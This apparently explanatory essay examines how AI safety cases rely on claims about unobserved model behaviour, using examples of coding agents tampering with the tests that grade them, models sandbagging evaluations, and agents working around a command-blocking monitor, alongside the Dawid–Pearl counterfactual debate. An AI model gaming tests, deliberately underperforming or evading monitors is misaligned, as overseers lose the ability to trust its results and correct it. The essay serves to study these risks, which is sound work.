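# Should safety cases rest on untestable claims about what a model would have done?

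## What a safety case asserts about unobserved behaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works have written them for decades, often because regulators required one for a licence. Since 2024, developers of the most capable AI systems have been adopting the idea. Much of what these developers need to argue concerns behaviour that nobody has observed, such as what a model will do with an opportunity it has not yet had, or what it would have done if an engineer had not stepped in. Experiments can settle some of these claims but not others, and whoever writes or reviews the safety case has to decide how far it can rely on the claims that no amount of testing would settle.

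### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments give reasons to think the system meets those objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope specifies the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

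Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. They use an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They break this down into a list of dangerous capabilities the model must lack. The evidence would include test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after release. They do not vouch for the soundness of this sketch.

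Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Arguments connect these levels, and unobserved behaviour comes in here. A test report records what a model did in a test, but the claim above it is about what the model will do in use, with other people, tasks and stakes, so the safety case needs an argument for why the result carries over. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at York who approach the subject from conventional safety engineering, found this argument missing from one framework for AI cyber risk. The framework had evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

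According to Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer of a safety case presumes the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof even for claims that nobody can check.

### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry first used safety cases formally in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics argued that following rules did not make companies examine the safety of their systems as a whole. There is little evidence that safety cases work better, though most practitioners think they do. Critics reply that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that safety cases give false assurance.

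The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme in 2024, taking its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. AISI reasoned that models at the time lacked the capabilities needed for the worst outcomes, such as irreversible loss of human control, so a safety case could rest on capability tests. It started early because more capable models might need a different kind of argument, which nobody yet knew how to write in full. AISI therefore set out to produce sketches, with guessed details for others to criticise, and conceded that anyone writing a safety case at that point would have to assume the results of experiments not yet run.

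Developers have since written the idea, or something close to it, into their own rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to prepare a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the level at which it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if no safeguards are in place. The trigger therefore also depends on a claim about what could happen under hypothetical conditions. For the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Google allows the safety case to draw on the model's propensities, meaning what it is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do.

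Anthropic made a similar shift. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this judgement required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that models with wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge "will not carry out sabotage" that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

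OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

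Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying much more than aircraft safety cases do on the fact that testers found nothing bad before release. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. The criticism seems fair, but it understates why AI developers rely so much on tests. As Buhl and colleagues point out, nobody understands the inner mechanisms of these models well, so developers have less design knowledge to argue from. Their safety cases therefore depend more on tests, and the gap between tested and untested conditions matters more.

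### One run of a model

In a drug trial the unit of study is a patient. For claims about a language model the natural unit is one run.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. The model works on a context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools have returned so far. The computer uses the weights and the context to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. A run is this process from a given starting context to the end.

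Even with the weights and starting context held fixed, the random draws can lead to different outcomes. A coding agent might delete a failing test in 3 runs out of 100 from an identical start. What the model does from that start is therefore described by a rate, although whether it deleted the test in run 41 is still a yes-or-no question. Testers can go back to the same start and try again, whereas doctors cannot return a patient to the moment before he took a pill. But a rerun with fresh draws is a new run and does not replay the old one.

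A claim about behaviour has a unit, an antecedent and an outcome. In the claim "if this model gets write access to the company's code, it will not insert a hidden flaw", the unit is a run of this version of the model on the company's tasks, the antecedent (the "if" part) is the model getting write access, and the outcome is whether the model inserts a hidden flaw. If a reviewer cannot name all three, the claim is not yet definite enough to test.

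### Observing a condition and setting it

A little notation keeps the later arguments short. X and Y take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Symbol | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the condition | whether Ann took an aspirin at noon | whether the context contains a notice that staff log the session |
| Y | the outcome observed | whether Ann has a headache at one | whether a coding agent tampers with the tests that grade its work |
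| Y_x | the outcome if X were set to x | Y_1: whether Ann would have a headache at one if someone gave her the aspirin | Y_1: whether the agent would tamper if someone put the notice in |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | the rate where the condition happened to hold | headaches among people who chose to take aspirin | tampering in sessions that happened to carry the notice |
| P(Y_1 = 1) | the rate if someone set the condition for everyone | headaches if everybody took aspirin | tampering if every session carried the notice |

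We observe only one of the two possible outcomes of each run. If the notice was there, Y equals Y_1, and we do not observe Y_0.

The two rates at the bottom of the table can differ a good deal. People who take aspirin mostly had a headache to begin with, so at one o'clock they may well have more headaches than people who took nothing, even though aspirin works. Deployment logs hold the same trap. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 sessions, half of them on hard tasks, and its administrators tend to put the notice on the hard projects. The numbers are invented:

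| Sessions with tampering | Notice present | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 24 of 400 (6%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Easy tasks | 1 of 100 (1%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All tasks | 25 of 500 (5%) | 18 of 500 (3.6%) |

Sessions with the notice had less tampering on both hard and easy tasks, even though the bottom row shows a higher overall rate for them in these logs. With half the sessions hard and half easy, the expected tampering rate would be 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5% if every session had the notice, and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% if none did.

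That calculation holds only if, among tasks of the same difficulty, the sessions with the notice were otherwise like those without it. A tester does not need this assumption if they can intervene, which means setting one variable from outside and leaving the rest of the system's workings as they were. For instance, the tester could toss a coin for each session to decide whether to include the notice.

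### Three kinds of claim

Some claims concern a condition that testers can set up. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides a good example. The researchers want developers to rule out harm from scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues an objective its developer did not intend, before they release a model. It is hard to test whether a model would scheme if it had a real chance, so the researchers tested two reasoning abilities that they believe scheming requires: stealth, roughly the ability to get round oversight, and situational awareness, the ability of a model to work out and use facts about its own deployment. Any tester can set tasks that require these abilities and count the successes.

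The substitution adds the premise that a model without these abilities cannot scheme harmfully by some other route. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an outside review of one such argument, in which the reviewers raised new concerns serious enough to affect the scope of the safety case and its use in decisions.

Other claims concern conditions that testers cannot or must not create. Anthropic's recommended claim about sabotage is one of these, because it concerns what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to cause irreversible damage, and no responsible tester would provide one. Testers can stage an opportunity instead, but the model may recognise that it is staged. Anthropic cites the growing ability of AI to "detect and manipulate testing" as a reason for making no guarantees.

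Sometimes the condition does not exist yet. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, which nobody can test in advance. The amount of observation required can also be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in ten million per year, by counting failures alone, a developer would need about 3 ÷ 0.0000001, or 30 million, independent years of deployment without a failure.

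The remaining claims are about what would have happened in a past run if something had been different. They tend to appear after an incident. Suppose an agent tampered with its tests in a session without the logging notice. The developer now adds the notice everywhere and writes in the safety case that the agent would have left the tests alone if the notice had been there.

Developers have good reason to ask about causes in this way. Google says a safety case may draw on the history and severity of related events. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of OpenAI's guidelines, reports that after a serious incident researchers are to look for the root cause using resampling experiments or ablations, which remove one ingredient to see what changes.

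Claims of the first two kinds are hypothetical claims. They concern what will happen if a condition is set up, and are written in terms of P(Y_x = 1). The claim about the past session is a counterfactual claim in the strict sense, because it also takes into account what did happen. It concerns P(Y_1 = 0 | X = 0, Y = 1), the probability that the agent would not have tampered with the notice present, given that it had no notice and did tamper. Many writers call all three kinds "counterfactual", which hides the difference that matters most for testing.

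### Meaningful, important and still uncheckable

The claim about the past session seems meaningful. A manager with no training in statistics can understand it and say what would make it true, although the statistician Philip Dawid has objected to basing causal conclusions on claims of this form. The claim is also important. If the notice would have prevented the tampering, the developer has dealt with the cause, and the incident is weak evidence about the system now in use. If not, the same thing can happen again with the notice in place.

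Now suppose the testers rerun the agent 1,000 times without the notice and 1,000 times with it, and it tampers in 60 runs without the notice and 35 with it. The notice clearly reduces tampering overall, but these rates don't show whether it would have prevented tampering in the session that went wrong. The agent might tamper either way in 35 of every 60 incidents, so that the notice averts the other 25. Or the notice might avert all 60 and provoke 35 others in runs that would otherwise have gone well. Both possibilities fit the rates exactly. More reruns of this sort will make the rates more precise but can't show which possibility is correct, because each run reveals only one of Y_0 and Y_1.

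The sabotage claim is uncheckable for a more practical reason. An experiment could in principle sample the behaviour, but the stakes are so high that testers cannot safely create the condition it requires.

If reviewers rejected every claim of either sort, developers could not argue about the events that safety cases are mainly meant to address. But accepting such claims on the developer's word would abandon the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

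## Finding the counterfactual claims in a safety case and restating them

Claims about unobserved behaviour rarely contain the word "would". A developer writes that a test was adequate, or that a model cannot do something, and the reviewer has to work out what unobserved behaviour would make that claim false. Two published inability arguments, one about cyberattacks and one about scheming, are good to practise on because they are laid out claim by claim.

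### Two published arguments

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model cannot seriously increase the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first chooses risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who looks for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of the next attacker up, who has one to three years of professional experience. Nobody can test that on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, in this case exercises that involve finding a string of text hidden in a target system, and shows that the model scores below a set threshold.

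Google DeepMind's scheming case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro when used inside the company. Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model, one whose objectives differ from its developer's, could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. They use test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which six people examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had examined Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way.

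Here are some of the claims in the two documents, with the unobserved behaviour each one depends on:

| Document | Claim, in brief | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber template | The model cannot uplift a technical non-expert | People of this skill, given the model, would not reach the next level |
| Cyber template | The proxy tasks are adequate | A model that fails the exercises would also be no real help in an attack |
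| Cyber template | The test brought out the model's full ability | No better effort by the testers would have scored higher |
| Cyber template | The model did not hold back | Had it tried, its score would have been the same |
| DeepMind case | Humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | Ordinary safeguards would stop an employee who tried |
| DeepMind case | The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned | With other objectives, it would still do no severe harm |

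### Conditions inside definitions

Goemans and colleagues keep their diagram short by defining its terms in an appendix, which contains some of the conditions. "Uplift" means that an attacker with the model performs like a more skilled attacker, so it involves a comparison with what people would manage unaided. Testers can estimate average uplift by giving the model to a random half of a group of volunteers, although volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. "Realistic setting" is harder to test because it covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing power with which people "may" use the model, including set-ups nobody has built yet. A reviewer who reads only the diagram will see the word "realistic" but not these conditions.

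### "The test brought out the model's full ability"

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Testers improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, or train the model further on examples of the task. If they say they brought out the model's full ability, they are claiming that no other method would have scored higher, including methods nobody has thought of. Testers could refute this claim by finding a method that scores higher, but they can't prove it no matter how many methods they try.

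For this reason *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability result as a lower bound and recommends that the developer publish it with the elicitation conditions. METR (2024) likewise warned evaluators that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

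Goemans and colleagues make the claim more manageable with another definition, which counts elicitation as inadequate only if it falls short of what the relevant attacker could foreseeably do. The testers then have to outdo a data analyst with $1,000, rather than everyone who might ever use the model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think this sort of claim may be justifiable where the danger is human misuse, especially if evaluators get better access than the public. Evaluators might retrain a version without safety training, for example, while users reach the model only through a monitored service. Where the danger is a model acting on its own, there is no attacker's budget to limit how hard evaluators must search, so they need to get close to the "true limit" of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have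 done this.

The attacker's means belong in the claim's "if" clause. Evaluators can then vary their own effort to check how much it matters. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is one guide to doing this, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, includes such experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators.

### "The model did not hold back"

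A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is sandbagging. Saying that a model did not sandbag means claiming that it would have scored the same if it had tried. Testers can't directly make a model try, so Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it instead, which here means training it further on worked solutions. If the model is concealing an ability, this training should bring it out.

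*The Elicitation Game* reports a direct test of such methods. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer both worked moderately well, while adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran was ineffective. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore better evidence of inability than a low score after only a search for better prompts. However, the researchers had trained the models to hide the abilities, and a model that held back without such training might not respond to fine-tuning in the same way. Goemans and colleagues add that the worked solutions may suit the model badly, or that the model may not apply what it learns to new tasks. In 2024 they thought existing models were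 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but anyone who reuses the template now has to argue that point again.

The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument found no measures against sandbagging in its tests for situational awareness, and no argument that ruled sandbagging out. A model with some situational awareness could recognise such a test and deliberately underperform. The reviewers conclude that the argument assumes the inability it sets out to show. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a low score is still more likely from a model that lacks the ability than from one that has it, and the reviewers do give the test results some weight.

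### The step from test to deployment

Goemans and colleagues call this step substitution. The developer replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about the exercises, and adds a supporting claim that the exercises are representative. They describe a proxy task as one on which performance is correlated with the dangerous ability. Yet they count the proxies as adequate only if failure on them implies that the risk is of no concern, and a correlation doesn't establish that. A model might do badly at finding hidden strings and still help an attacker in some other way. Barnett and Thiergart state the requirement more exactly, saying that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. They doubt that anyone can show this for models acting on their own, which may find methods that no human would use.

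Goemans and colleagues say openly which claims they assume without support. One is that sandbagging and lack of effort by the testers are the only important ways for a test to miss an ability.

In DeepMind's case, the step from the test results to a claim about deployment is a long one. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the tests cover a single session, whereas a deployed agent may have memory that builds up over many sessions, along with other tools and instructions. The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show these particular behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the situational awareness that would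 matter in deployment. They gave no numerical scores because the inputs would have been too subjective.

### "The safeguard would have stopped it"

This sentence means that the safeguard would have caught the act and that someone or something would have responded before the harm was done. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind apply this claim to people first. They assume that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and infer that a model under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees to succeed.

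The reviewers found no case studies or formal analysis supporting this premise, and they offer counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither loss required stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute the premise as worded. Both were accidents, so they provide little evidence about how often oversight would stop deliberate sabotage.

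Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) encountered the same premise in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they imagined a robotics company that wanted to use Gemini as a coding agent and reuse DeepMind's safety case for it. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the external review. One obstacle was that the safety case relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. They conclude that DeepMind's "inability argument" was in fact a control argument, which holds that a model is safe because of the safeguards around it. They also expect inability arguments to stop being viable for the most capable models, in which case more safety cases will depend on claims about safeguards.

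### Six fields for restating a claim

A writer or reviewer can restate any of these claims by filling in six fields:

- **Version:** which model, with which tools, memory and monitors around it.
- **Antecedent:** the condition under which the claim is supposed to hold.
- **Held fixed:** what stays as it was when the condition changes.
- **Outcome:** what counts as the behaviour happening, and by when.
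- **How often:** the rate claimed, and over which runs.
- **Evidence:** what someone has observed, and what result would overturn the claim.

The field people most often leave blank is probably "held fixed", and it can change the meaning of a claim completely. Take the agent that tampers with the tests that grade its work. After an incident the developer writes, "The monitor would have stopped it." The monitor is a program that reads each command and blocks suspicious ones. The sentence has at least two readings:

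| Field | The monitor reads the recorded commands | The monitor runs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The current monitor | The current agent, its tools and the current monitor |
| Antecedent | Someone feeds the monitor the log of the session | The monitor is on when a session of this kind begins |
| Held fixed | Every command the agent issued | The task, the instructions and the tools, but not the agent's commands |
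| Outcome | The monitor blocks the tampering command before it runs | The tests are intact at the end of the session |
| How often | In this session | In all but 5 of every 1,000 sessions |
| Evidence | The monitor's verdict on the log | The results of many new sessions with the monitor on |

The test for the left-hand column takes only minutes. The right-hand column requires running the agent again, because an agent that gets an error message may look for another way to finish its task. Rerunning the agent also replaces the claim about one past session with a claim about a rate.

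The two tests can give very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent tampers in 60 of 1,000 sessions without the monitor. When the developer runs the monitor on those 60 logs, it blocks the tampering in 57, which suggests that 3 sessions in 1,000 would still end badly. The developer then runs 1,000 new sessions with the monitor on. In some of them, the agent alters a different file that the tests depend on after it is blocked, and 20 sessions end with corrupted tests. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. The developer would have met the target of 5 in 1,000 on the logs but missed it in the new sessions, which are what matter for a safety case about future use.

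The same field helps clarify DeepMind's phrase "even if it was misaligned", which the reviewers list as untestable. If the model's weights stay fixed, the phrase can only mean "whatever its objectives turn out to be". The claim is then about ability, and testers can look for counterexamples by getting the model to attempt harmful tasks in a contained setting. If the phrase means that the model has been given different objectives, its weights must change too, and the claim is about other models that DeepMind might have trained. Researchers could build and test a few of those, but far too many would remain untested. "Untestable" therefore seems about right for the claim about other models, but too strong for the claim about ability.

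Filling in a field does not make its content well founded. In their safety case for an imaginary robotics company, Barrett and colleagues specified the model and its software, limited the claim to three months and required a fresh check whenever the model version changed. They also set a target of 1 in 10,000 for the main claim, but noted as an objection to their own case that nobody had derived that number from anything.

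### What safety engineers would change

Feakins and colleagues criticised the cyber template's claim about novel cyberattacks for resting directly on evidence, namely monitoring, a policy for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The missing argument is the conditional claim that if a new kind of attack began, staff would notice it and withdraw the model in time. Writing this down makes the objections easy to see, and Goemans and colleagues raise them elsewhere in the template. Harm could occur before monitoring detects it, developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The external reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's case, which cites evidence directly for its claims without explaining why it supports them.

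Feakins and colleagues think such faults come from a wider departure from established practice, in which AI developers mostly use the safety case to justify a system they have already built. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document rubber-stamps an earlier decision. They propose that developers start with the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce it where they can. Developers would record each hazard and their response to it in a hazard log, and a named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. This work would continue from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They sketch an argument of this kind for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, with separate controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

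The proposal would add evidence that current AI safety cases mostly lack, such as what a developer did to its training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, but it would still leave claims about unobserved behaviour. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Those rates come from tests, so a risk owner who accepts "under 1%" for deployment is assuming, as everyone else does, that test results will hold in use. The hazard log does at least make a named person answerable for that assumption.

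Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, they argue, development of high-risk systems should stop. The effect of this requirement would depend largely on the wording regulators accepted, since a developer could comply by declaring that it "assumes adequate elicitation", which leaves a reviewer nothing to check. Barrett and colleagues describe a stricter practice in the railway and car industries, where the maker of a component states the conditions of use under which its safety claim holds and what the buyer must do to maintain them. They recommend the same for AI models. Under that rule, DeepMind would have had to list the oversight its claim relied on, and the robotics company would have known from the start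 that it had to supply its own oversight.

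## Are such claims meaningful? The critique of counterfactuals and the interventionist reply

Filling in the six fields makes a claim definite, but a definite claim may still be neither true nor false. A reviewer can know exactly which agent, session and logging notice a developer means by "it would have left the tests alone", and still wonder what could make that sentence true. Statisticians have argued about sentences like this since 2000, mostly with medical examples. That year, Philip Dawid published *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, replied in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*. They largely agree about what each kind of experiment can measure, but disagree about whether it makes sense to talk about what no experiment can measure.

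### Two outcomes that nobody sees together

If Ann takes an aspirin, we never see how her headache would have gone without it. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a passage that Pearl quotes, Dawid objected that we can never observe such outcomes or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid 2014) calls Holland's problem "a self-created problem", because it arises only for someone who assumes that both outcomes exist.

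His main argument is that two models can agree about all possible data and still disagree about individuals. Here is a simplified version of his example, with invented numbers. Headaches last 90 minutes on average without aspirin and 60 minutes with it. In both groups the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Aspirin therefore saves 30 minutes on average, but how much it saves each person depends on the correlation between that person's two times:

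| Correlation between the two times | Standard deviation of the time saved | People for whom aspirin makes the headache longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | None |
| 0 | 28 minutes | 14% |
| −1 | 40 minutes | 23% |

All three rows predict the same headaches in the treated group and the same in the untreated group, so a trial that gives each headache one treatment can't distinguish them, however many people take part. Dawid concludes that statements about individual savings come from the model a statistician happened to choose. He considers such mathematical expressions unnecessary at best and "dangerously misleading" at worst.

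Dawid also complained of fatalism, because writing down Ann's two outcomes as a pair seems to treat both as settled before she decides what to take. Dawid and Senn (2023) add, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, that events after the pill also affect the headache, so it's hard to see how both outcomes could be settled at noon. Even if the universe is deterministic, nobody has the information needed to predict the outcomes, so they see no point in imagining what we would do if we had it.

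Pearl answers that the pair belongs to the whole situation and not to the person. Let u stand for everything apart from the treatment that might affect the outcome, including whatever happens afterwards. Once u is fixed, the outcome depends only on the treatment, and with two treatments and two outcomes it can do so in just four ways. In the case of the agent and the logging notice, each run must be one of four kinds. The last two columns give the two possibilities from the earlier example, in which the agent tampered in 60 of 1,000 runs without the notice and 35 of 1,000 with it:

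| Kind of run | Without the notice | With the notice | Possibility A | Possibility B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tampers | Clean | Clean | 940 | 905 |
| Notice prevents tampering | Tampers | Clean | 25 | 60 |
| Notice provokes tampering | Clean | Tampers | 0 | 35 |
| Tampers either way | Tampers | Tampers | 35 | 0 |

This mostly answers the charge of fatalism, since nobody objects to the idea that a complete description of events settles how they turn out. But it assumes that such a description exists. For a language model, u would have to include the random draws that pick each piece of text, and whether those draws belong in the description matters a good deal.

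### What a decision needs

Dawid instead treats causal questions as decision problems. Suppose Ann has a headache and can take aspirin or not. She needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last if she takes it and another for how long it will last if she doesn't. She then works out her expected loss under each and chooses the option with the smaller loss. Dawid points out that whatever loss she assigns to a long headache, the calculation uses only these two distributions, not the correlation between the two durations.

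The same goes for the developer with the logging notice. Suppose an episode of tampering costs $1,000 to repair, and the notice costs $10 a session because some users dislike it. Without the notice, the expected cost is 0.06 × $1,000 = $60 a session. With it, the expected cost is 0.035 × $1,000 + $10 = $45. The developer should add the notice whether possibility A or B is true.

Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, says that Ann should estimate the two distributions from headaches she regards as exchangeable with her own, meaning roughly that she has no reason to expect one to turn out differently from another given the same treatment. If evening headaches last longer than morning ones and she knows which are which, she can't simply pool them. She could also use only her own past headaches, and might well get a different distribution. Dawid accepts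 this, and says there is no "objective" distribution to uncover. Every rate in a safety case has the same problem, because it describes deployment only if the reviewer agrees that the test sessions are like the deployed ones in the ways that matter.

Dawid used two questions to separate what he calls the effects of causes from the causes of effects. The first is "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" The second is "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" The method answers only the first. In the terms used here, the first question, about the future, is hypothetical, and the second, about the past, is counterfactual.

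Courts have to answer questions like the one about the past when they assign blame, and Dawid concedes that "some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable" there. But he objects that people use the same methods for both questions, and so bring untestable assumptions into ordinary decisions that don't need them.

### Ohm's law and the second headache

Pearl thinks the word "counterfactual" is a misnomer, because every scientific law implies claims of this kind. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current through it, so a resistor that shows 10 volts at 2 amps would have shown 15 volts at 3 amps. We can't send both currents through the same resistor at the same moment, but nobody thinks the claim is metaphysical. We test the law by changing the current and taking another reading.

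This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a claim is meaningless just because it is about an unobserved case, but it helps less with Ann. We can infer something about the first moment from the second reading only because the resistor behaves the same way each time, and an agent that tampers in 60 of 1,000 runs from an identical start does not.

Pearl's other argument is a dilemma. If a conclusion makes no practical difference, bad assumptions behind it do no harm. If it does make a difference, we can test the assumptions by seeing how decisions based on it turn out. He therefore finds it inconsistent of Dawid to call the question about the past both important and untestable.

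The dilemma overlooks decisions that people make because they care about the counterfactual itself. Suppose the developer promises to compensate a customer if the notice would have prevented the incident. The counterfactual determines whether the customer should be paid, but nothing that happens later will show whether the payment was right. The same claim may also guide future policy. Later sessions then test it, but only as a claim about the rate of tampering with the notice in place.

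Pearl does propose testing the aspirin question directly, by watching the same people through several headaches. He reads "the aspirin helped" as shorthand for a prediction that this person will benefit next time, given that they recovered last time. He says the test assumes that a person's characteristics don't change.

It matters what has to stay constant. Suppose a trial finds that headaches go within an hour 80% of the time with aspirin and 50% of the time without. Imagine first that each person responds the same way every time. Of every 100 people, 30 recover only with aspirin, 50 recover either way and 20 don't recover. Of the 80 who recover with aspirin, 30 needed it, so the probability that it helped any given one of them is 37.5%. We can measure this with Pearl's experiment. If we withhold aspirin from those 80 people at their next headache, 30 will still have it an hour later.

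Now suppose everyone has the same chance of recovering within an hour, 80% with aspirin and 50% without, and each headache's outcome is independent of the others. If we withhold aspirin from the 80 who recovered when they next have a headache, 40 will still have it an hour later, so the experiment gives 50%. But that is the rate at which untreated headaches persist in everyone, not the probability that aspirin cured Monday's headache. Given the trial results, that probability could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%, and studying more headaches won't narrow the range.

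So Pearl's test settles the question about the past only if a person's outcome under each treatment, and not just the chance of that outcome, stays the same from one headache to the next. The experiment is still worth doing, because it can tell these two populations apart and an ordinary trial can't. We can also check the assumption by giving the same person the same treatment repeatedly. Dawid and Senn doubt that individual effects are stable, and cite a study by Shumaker and Metzler in which each volunteer took two formulations of a drug twice each. The results showed no sign that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person, and the average over all the volunteers was a better guide than a volunteer's own result. This is rather weak evidence about medicine in general, since two formulations of one drug should behave alike in everybody.

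When testers rerun a language model from an identical start, they can see that the outcome varies even though the chances of each outcome stay the same. Pearl's test therefore can't settle what the agent would have done in the run that went wrong.

### Filtering the questions or banning the language

Pearl accepts that the data cannot answer some counterfactual questions. He wants analysts to find out which ones by checking whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Dawid would rather use a language in which nobody can ask the unanswerable questions. Pearl compares this to banning division to stop people dividing by zero. He challenged Dawid to express the probability that the aspirin helped without using counterfactuals. Dawid has since listed which expressions in the counterfactual language have a counterpart in his own. He writes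 "no parallel" for the joint distribution of the two outcomes and regards this as an advantage.

Pearl also argues that the richer language of counterfactuals helps people make discoveries. He says that most of the important results in causal inference could have been derived without counterfactuals, but in fact weren't. One of his examples is a set of limits on a treatment's effect in trials where some patients don't take what they are given. Dawid had approved of these limits, and Pearl pointed out that they are reached when patients behave in exactly the predetermined way that Dawid called fatalistic. Dawid reports that Pearl and a colleague, Balke, assumed predetermined behaviour when they derived the limits, and that he himself later showed the assumption was unnecessary. This seems to support both Pearl and Dawid, since the limits didn't depend on the assumption but were first found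 by people willing to make it.

### Woodward on interventions

The philosopher James Woodward gave the fullest account of why experiments tell us about cases nobody has observed, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, which philosophers call interventionism, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. He defines an intervention quite strictly. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to decide whether a session carries the logging notice. The toss counts as an intervention on the notice, for the purpose of studying tampering, if it meets four conditions:

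- The toss causes the notice to be there or not.
- It overrides everything else that would normally decide this, such as an administrator's judgement.
- It affects tampering only through the notice. A script that adds the notice and also resets the test files would fail this condition.
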